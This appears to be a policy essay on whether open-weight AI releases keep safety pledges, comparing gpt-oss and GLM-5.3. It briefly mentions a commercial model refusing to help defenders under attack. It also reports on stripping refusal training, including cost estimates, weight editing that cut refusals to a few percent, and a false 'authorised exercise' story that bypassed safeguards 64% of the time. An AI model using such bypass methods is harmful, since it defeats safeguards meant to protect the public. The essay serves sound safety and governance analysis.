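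Takedowns stop working once someone has kept a copy. The model-sharing site Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that thousands of models from that site reappeared on Hugging Face. Those were mostly image models, but the same thing can happen with language models. Casper and colleagues note that platforms also struggle to find violations among so many uploads, and testing each one would take a lot of computing.

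A developer that releases open weights can't take credit for a platform's policy, which it doesn't control, but it can look for copies of its models that have had their refusal training removed and report them. According to Gilbert + Tobin, the code's examples of monitoring after release include watching software repositories and public forums, which a developer can do even when it can't see individual users. Nvidia may have to do more, because it has bought Hugging Face, according to Stokel-Walker. Nvidia publishes weights and signed the White House accord, so critics could reasonably ask whether the controls it promised extend to the platform.

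### Why a later fix misses some copies

Downloaded copies of a model keep working whatever its developer does later. If the developer finds a serious fault and publishes a corrected version, everyone who has the old file has to learn about the new one, download it and choose to use it.

Honest users may have good reasons to delay installing a corrected version. A hospital that has tested one version for a year will not want to replace it immediately. A company that has fine-tuned the old version has to repeat that work on the new one, and an add-on trained for the old weights may not work properly with the new ones. An attacker has no reason to update. Even if 99% of users install the correction, anyone who wants the faulty version can keep it or get it from the remaining 1%.

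A government can withdraw a hosted model. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models a month before Kimi K3's launch. No government could have withdrawn Kimi K3 in the same way after 27 July.

Developers have to allow for undiscovered faults when they decide whether to publish a model's weights. Özcan and colleagues warn that the dangers of an open-weight model may become clear only after a major misuse. Publishing corrections is still worthwhile because it protects the people who install them.

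### Suitable effort and guaranteed outcomes

Under an obligation of means, a measure counts only if the developer used it in a way that could make a difference. The table gives a reasonable standard for each measure, and the last column covers whether the measure could secure a promised outcome, such as keeping severe risk below a threshold.

| Measure | Obligation of means | Obligation of result |
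| --- | --- | --- |
| Staged release | Counts if findings from the hosted stage could have delayed or cancelled publication | Only if the developer withholds the weights when the risk is too high |
| Holding back the best version | Counts if the published version is clearly less dangerous | Yes for the private version, while its weights stay secure |
| Companion filters | Count if the developer tests and maintains them and other companies use them | No |
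| Licence or use policy | Counts for little unless the developer looks for breaches and acts on them | No |
| Reporting stripped copies | Counts if the developer searches regularly and follows up | No |
| Publishing corrections | Counts if the developer acts quickly and tells users | No |

A developer usually needs several of these measures because each covers a different group of people. Filters help companies that want to behave well, and takedowns deter people who would not remove a model's refusal training themselves. Neither is adequate against a skilled attacker, so a developer that relies on them for a model with dangerous abilities has chosen the wrong measures, however carefully it implements them. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) adds that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk, so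 a signatory can't comply with just a licence and a warning.

An obligation of result is harder to meet because most of these measures depend on someone else's cooperation. A company has to install the filter, a user has to obey the licence, and a platform has to act on the report. People planning serious harm won't cooperate, and one of them may be enough to carry out a biological attack.

A defender of open release could reply that promises about risk usually concern probability, not certainty. If takedowns and filters discourage half of the people who might attempt an attack, they could bring a borderline risk below the threshold. That is possible, but the developer would need evidence of how many capable attackers these measures discourage, and that evidence is as hard to get as it is for refusals. A developer that withholds the weights does not need this estimate, because no one else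 gets a copy.

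## Judging whether a release keeps the pledge

A developer that publishes weights can try to show either that removing the safeguards would cost more than anyone would spend, or that the model stays below the danger threshold after someone removes them. No tested defence comes close to making removal that expensive. In 2025, however, OpenAI made a reasonable case that gpt-oss was safe enough to publish even without its refusals.

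### What a number of training steps costs

A rough way to convert training steps into money is

cost = *r* × *s* × *h* × *g* × *p* + *d*

where *r* is the number of tries, *s* is the number of steps in each try, *h* is the hours per step, *g* is the number of GPUs, *p* is the rent for one GPU for one hour, and *d* covers data and labour.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer reports that its model's refusals survive 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Each step takes 30 seconds on 16 GPUs, which rent for $2 an hour each, so one try takes about 42 hours and costs about $1,300. An attacker who needs 40 tries and spends $20,000 on data and labour would pay about $73,000. Outside testers have so far confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at best, and at these prices a 500-step try costs about $130.

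Removing ordinary refusal training costs less than the hypothetical total, even for a very large model. Vonk reports that Anthropic removed the refusals from Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in about 2,200 GPU-hours, for roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200.

### One successful attacker is enough

Suppose 1,000 people want a stripped copy of a model and 999 of them give up. The last one succeeds and posts the result online. The other 999 can now download it without any skill in fine-tuning. If the attack cost *C* and *N* people use the result, the cost per user is

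*C* / *N*

plus the cost of a download. At $73,000 and 10,000 users, that is $7.30 each. Even an attack costing $5 million would come to $500 each, and as more people use the copy, the figure approaches zero.

A safeguard should therefore be judged by the least effort that anyone willing to share the stripped model would need to remove it, rather than by the average effort across attackers. That person may not want to harm anybody. Some people strip models as a hobby, for security research or to make money. If a company sells access to a stripped model, its customers also don't need the hardware to run it. This matters for GLM-5.3, which, as Vonk notes, is too large for a laptop and needs data-centre equipment.

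### How much resistance, and for how long

Let *B* be the most that anyone willing to share a stripped copy would spend. The safeguard works only while the cost of removing it is above *B*. That cost falls as people find better methods. If it starts at *C*₀ and halves every *k* months, a safeguard that has to last *T* months needs

*C*₀ > *B* × 2^(*T*/*k*)

Suppose *B* is $1 million and the safeguard has to last two years. If the cost of removal halves every six months, it has to be more than $16 million on release day, or more than $64 million if it halves every four months. Four months is not a pessimistic assumption, because the computing time needed to strip refusal training from Llama models fell at least tenfold between 2023 and 2024. Those models had no special defence, though, and nobody knows how quickly the cost of breaking a good defence would fall.

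A safeguard only has to make removal cost as much as the cheapest other way to get the same abilities, because attackers will use the other way once removal costs more. For a model like the larger Llama 3, whose pretraining would cost about $13 million in computing time, that amount is not far from the figures above. A mature safeguard for such a model would therefore make removing its safeguards nearly as expensive as replacing the model.

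The safeguard also has to last until the model's dangerous abilities stop mattering. That can happen because defenders have prepared, for example by fixing the software flaws the model can find, or because someone publishes an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. In 2026, such a model soon appeared for hacking. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, Moonshot released the more capable Kimi K3 about six weeks later, and GLM-5.3 overtook Kimi K3 after another month. A perfect safeguard on GLM-5.2 would have delayed attackers' access to that level of hacking ability by about six weeks. If every developer had been as careful, the safeguard might have been useful for years.

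### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The other way to defend a release is to assume that the safeguards will fail. The developer removes the refusals itself, makes the model as dangerous as it can, and compares the result with a threshold set beforehand.

OpenAI took this approach with gpt-oss-120b, using the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. After removing the refusals, Wallace and colleagues further trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on hacking contests.

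OpenAI mainly compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had already placed below High. It used a version of o3 that did not refuse biology requests, so that the comparison measured ability. The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and beat it by one point on the fourth, which covered practical knowledge that scientists seldom write down. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, the modified model scored about the same as o3 on average.

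The version trained for hacking hardly improved on the original gpt-oss. The original had not refused any of the hacking tests, so removing its refusals gained nothing, and the extra training raised its score on professional-level contest problems by less than the margin of error. On simulated networks, which require several steps in sequence, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably draw attention to an attacker on a live system.

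"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" compared gpt-oss with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. A modified version of gpt-oss was generally the best at biology, though often by a small margin. On most of the biology tests, at least one of the other models scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. The paper concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available.

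Some weaknesses in the study could make gpt-oss look safer than it is. The training sets were small, the tools were simple, and an attacker could add back biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI had also roughly halved several biology datasets before pretraining, but gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction, so the reduction should count for little as a safeguard. The study could also make gpt-oss look riskier than it is relative to other open models, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models and so underestimated what an attacker could already do with them.

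Özcan and colleagues criticise OpenAI for relying on a moving target and its own internal framework, and for deciding without external oversight. The moving-target criticism is fair when applied to the comparison with other open models, which improve every few months. It applies less to the High threshold, although OpenAI could rewrite that too. The oversight criticism is also mostly right. SecureBio helped run some of the tests and other outside groups gave feedback, but OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss was below High.

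### Stronger models in 2026

A developer could repeat OpenAI's test on a model released in 2026 but could not assume the same result. According to Wallace and colleagues, gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches. General progress in AI removes those weaknesses without any special training in hacking. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High.

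GLM-5.3 is much closer to being dangerous without its refusals. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular had it attempt 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model. In Anthropic's tests, which Vonk summarises, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack from a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld, did so in 56.

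These tests show that Z.ai could not rely on OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss and needed its own evidence that GLM-5.3 would be safe enough with its refusal training removed. They don't prove that GLM-5.3 would count as High, because they don't use OpenAI's threshold.

### Marginal risk and how it adds up

A developer whose model fails such a test might still argue that its marginal risk is close to zero. If attackers can already download an equally capable model stripped of its safeguards, withholding the new one mainly deprives honest users of it. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for earlier releases because it could not intervene after release.

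The argument can be correct for every release and still lead to a bad outcome. Suppose the danger threshold is 50 on some scale, the best open model scores 30, and each new release scores 3 points higher than the last. The seventh release scores 51, which crosses the threshold even though each developer added only 3 points. Wallace and colleagues warned of this pattern and advised open releasers to consider absolute risk as well.

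The steps in 2026 were larger than that. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found GLM-5.2 about as capable at hacking as a closed model from February. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, Z.ai reported 24.4% for GLM-5.2. CAISI measured 32% for Kimi K3 and later 61.1% for GLM-5.3. Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, though scores from different testers are not strictly comparable. On either figure, GLM-5.3 was far ahead of earlier open models, so Z.ai could not easily defend releasing it by pointing to them.

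A closed model that only vetted customers can use is a poor baseline for one that anyone can download, because risk depends on what attackers can use. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The developer's case would therefore be weak if it relied on CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 is about four months behind the best American closed models.

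In terms of marginal risk, one careless developer can also undo the work of others. An attacker who can choose among equally capable models has to break only the easiest one, so if nine have strong safeguards and a tenth has none, the attacker will use the tenth. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company could freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considered too dangerous to release openly.

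A careful developer can still give defenders time to prepare. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that selected defenders used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before comparable models became widely available. This is Anthropic's account of its own programme, and the figure counts vulnerabilities found, not fixed, but the delay seems to have been useful.

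### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu, unveiled GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and gave selected security partners access during the delay. Z.ai acknowledged "clear dual-use risks" in its launch post, which traeai quotes. According to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai wrote in the model card that the model's hacking abilities had developed faster than expected. Z.ai therefore knew before publication that the model was unusually capable in a dangerous area.

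The delay was an improvement on common practice. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of open weights.

Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai listed three layers of protection: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the refusal training necessarily comes with the weights.

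The weights came out on 28 August. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that on 31 August an American startup launched a version with many of the refusals removed. The startup advertised it for offensive hacking and security testing that other models refuse to do. It told Wright that its models still won't produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm, so it had added or kept some limits.

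A month after the release, Fasano and colleagues published tests of simple techniques for getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards. The least successful, telling the model a false story about an authorised exercise, worked 64% of the time, and the most successful, editing the model's weights, worked 100% of the time. *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) reports that the original model refused about 90% of requests on three standard sets of harmful requests, while the edited version refused 3%, 2% and 12%. Anthropic found no significant loss of ability in the edited version.

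Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it benefits when people consider open weights dangerous. The refusal results are still credible because they match what independent researchers have found on other models since 2023. Anthropic's claim that the release lacks "meaningful safeguards" is more of a judgement, because Z.ai built some safeguards and the dispute is over whether they could be expected to matter once the weights were public.

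### Judging both releases

OpenAI and Z.ai both signed the Seoul commitments, so both releases can be judged against them. The commitments apply only to frontier models, and OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss was not one because it was weaker than o3. Z.ai would find that argument harder to make about GLM-5.3, because its own results put the model slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding software flaws, though behind both at exploiting them. The table assumes that the pledge covers both releases.

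| Reading of the pledge | gpt-oss | GLM-5.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal act | Kept. OpenAI trained refusals, set a threshold and followed a process for applying it | Kept as far as building safeguards goes. Z.ai would also have to show that it set thresholds |
| Obligation of means | Probably kept. OpenAI tested a stripped and strengthened version before release | Probably broken, unless Z.ai can show that it tested a stripped version and had good reason to consider it safe |
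| Obligation of result | Kept, as far as the tests can show | Unsettled without a threshold. Broken if the threshold rules out a public model that can build working cyberattacks with little human help |

People have removed the refusal training from both models, so the releases differ mainly in the evidence about what each model could do without refusals. The hundreds of stripped copies of gpt-oss are weak evidence that OpenAI broke its pledge, because OpenAI had assumed people would make them and had tested the model accordingly. The stripped copies of GLM-5.3 matter much more because that model is much better at hacking.

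Z.ai could reasonably argue that it met the obligation of means, because few open releasers test stripped versions of their models and a two-week delay with outside partners already went beyond best practice. But under paragraph I of the Seoul text, companies are to consider how well their mitigations work against foreseeable misuse, and by August 2026 the removal of refusals from open-weight models was easy to foresee. The test would also have taken little compute. Anthropic used 2,200 GPU-hours, equivalent to about seven GPUs running for the two weeks of the delay.

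The verdict on OpenAI is less certain than it may look in the table, because OpenAI chose the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged the results. Outsiders can read the published reasoning, but they have to trust that the company tried hard enough in its tests to make its own model dangerous.

### Whether such pledges mean anything

Critics who consider these pledges empty can make a good case from the two releases. A signatory writes its own threshold, tests its own model and decides whether it has passed. Özcan and colleagues point out that without transparency and common standards, outsiders can't verify whether a company has implemented its safety framework or whether the framework works. They cite Meta, which in 2025 released its most advanced open models without publishing an assessment against its own framework. If OpenAI and Z.ai can both say they kept the same promise, the promise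 doesn't help anyone tell a careful release from a careless one.

This criticism succeeds against the formal reading, under which refusal training is enough even if it lasts three days. It is less convincing against the reading that treats the pledge as an obligation of means, because that reading does distinguish between the two releases. However, outsiders can tell them apart only because OpenAI chose to publish a detailed study. A company that publishes nothing leaves its critics with less evidence, which is a serious flaw in any voluntary pledge.

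Others would judge an open release by weighing its marginal risk against its benefits. In a July 2026 letter that Wright describes, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without the cost of training one. He also argued that a large community of researchers can make safeguards more effective. Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed the letter.

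The best examples for this position come from cyber defence. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that when AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company turned to GLM-5.2 after a commercial model refused to help. A strict rule against releasing capable hacking models would have denied the defenders that option.

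These defensive benefits are a good reason to publish some models and to give defenders early access to others, but they don't prevent many small increases in risk from adding up. They also depend on the kind of harm. Software companies can use a hacking model to find and fix their own flaws, but a hospital can't use a model's knowledge of pathogens to make its patients immune. The argument from marginal risk and defensive benefit is therefore stronger for a model that is good at hacking than for one that could help with a biological attack.

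A third group wants separate duties for open releasers. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers with stricter release conditions for more capable models. AISI considers full-access audits, in which auditors can modify the model, one of the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risks. It also calls a worst-case test after adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step. The argument for separate duties is that a pledge written for every developer fits open releasers badly. It may require them to monitor users they cannot see but omit the test from which outsiders would learn most about the release.

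The main objection is cost. OpenAI used its own best training methods on gpt-oss and assumed an attacker with millions of dollars, a test that a university laboratory could not match. Tiers deal with most of this problem, because a very small model doesn't need a million-dollar test of whether it can design a pathogen. Model sizes vary widely, and Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others. Separate duties seem the best of the three approaches, provided that they use an absolute threshold and don't let developers justify a release by comparing it with the previous one.

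### A clause that an auditor could check

A pledge for the most capable open models could read as follows:

1. Before publishing a model's weights, the developer publishes a threshold for each severe risk, stated as something the model must not be able to do.
2. The developer removes the model's refusals and trains it further in each area of risk. It spends at least $1 million on this, or 5% of what the model cost to train if that is less.
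3. An outside evaluator with full access to the modified model reports whether it stays below every threshold.
4. The developer publishes the weights only if it does, whatever other models are available.
5. The developer publishes a dated summary of the tests and their cost, and repeats them every six months for as long as it distributes the weights. If the model crosses a threshold, the developer stops distributing it.

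An open-weight developer can meet this clause by publishing a model that is weak in the dangerous areas, filtering its training data until the modified model passes, or keeping the weights private. It doesn't have to invent a safeguard that nobody can remove. An auditor can check each part of the clause against a document, a bill for computing time or the evaluator's report. The amounts and the interval are starting points, and developers would have to raise the amounts if attackers began to spend more.

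Neither company had agreed to this clause, so the next table tests the clause and is not a further verdict on the companies.

| Part | gpt-oss | GLM-5.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | Met. OpenAI had defined High | Z.ai would have to supply one |
| Modified version | Met in kind. An auditor would still need the bill, because the study gives the imagined attacker's budget and not OpenAI's spending | Z.ai would have to show that it made one. Anthropic did so after the release |
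| Outside evaluator | Partly met. SecureBio helped with some tests, but OpenAI reached the conclusion itself | Not met by partner access alone. The partners would have had to test a modified version |
| Release decision | Met on OpenAI's own conclusion | Fails if the threshold rules out building working attacks with little human help |
| Summary and repeat tests | Met for the summary. Repeat tests would have been a new duty | Z.ai would have to publish the results of a modified version |

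The clause is clear in the most important case. Z.ai could have gone ahead with its August launch and let its security partners use GLM-5.3, but it would have had to withhold the weights until an outside evaluator had tested a version with its refusal training removed. OpenAI could probably have published gpt-oss after giving an outsider more say over the result.

A developer could still choose a threshold so high that no model reaches it. Stating thresholds as concrete abilities makes this easier to notice, but an auditor who only checks compliance can't correct it. Governments or an independent body would have to set the thresholds, or at least a minimum standard for them.

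Part 4 could also stop a signatory from publishing a model no more dangerous than one already online, while a competitor that never signed publishes something worse. Dropping the words "whatever other models are available" would solve that problem, but it would let signatories go back to measuring each release against the last one. A better exception would let an outside body approve such a release after comparing stripped versions of both models, so that the developer doesn't decide whether its own model adds little risk.
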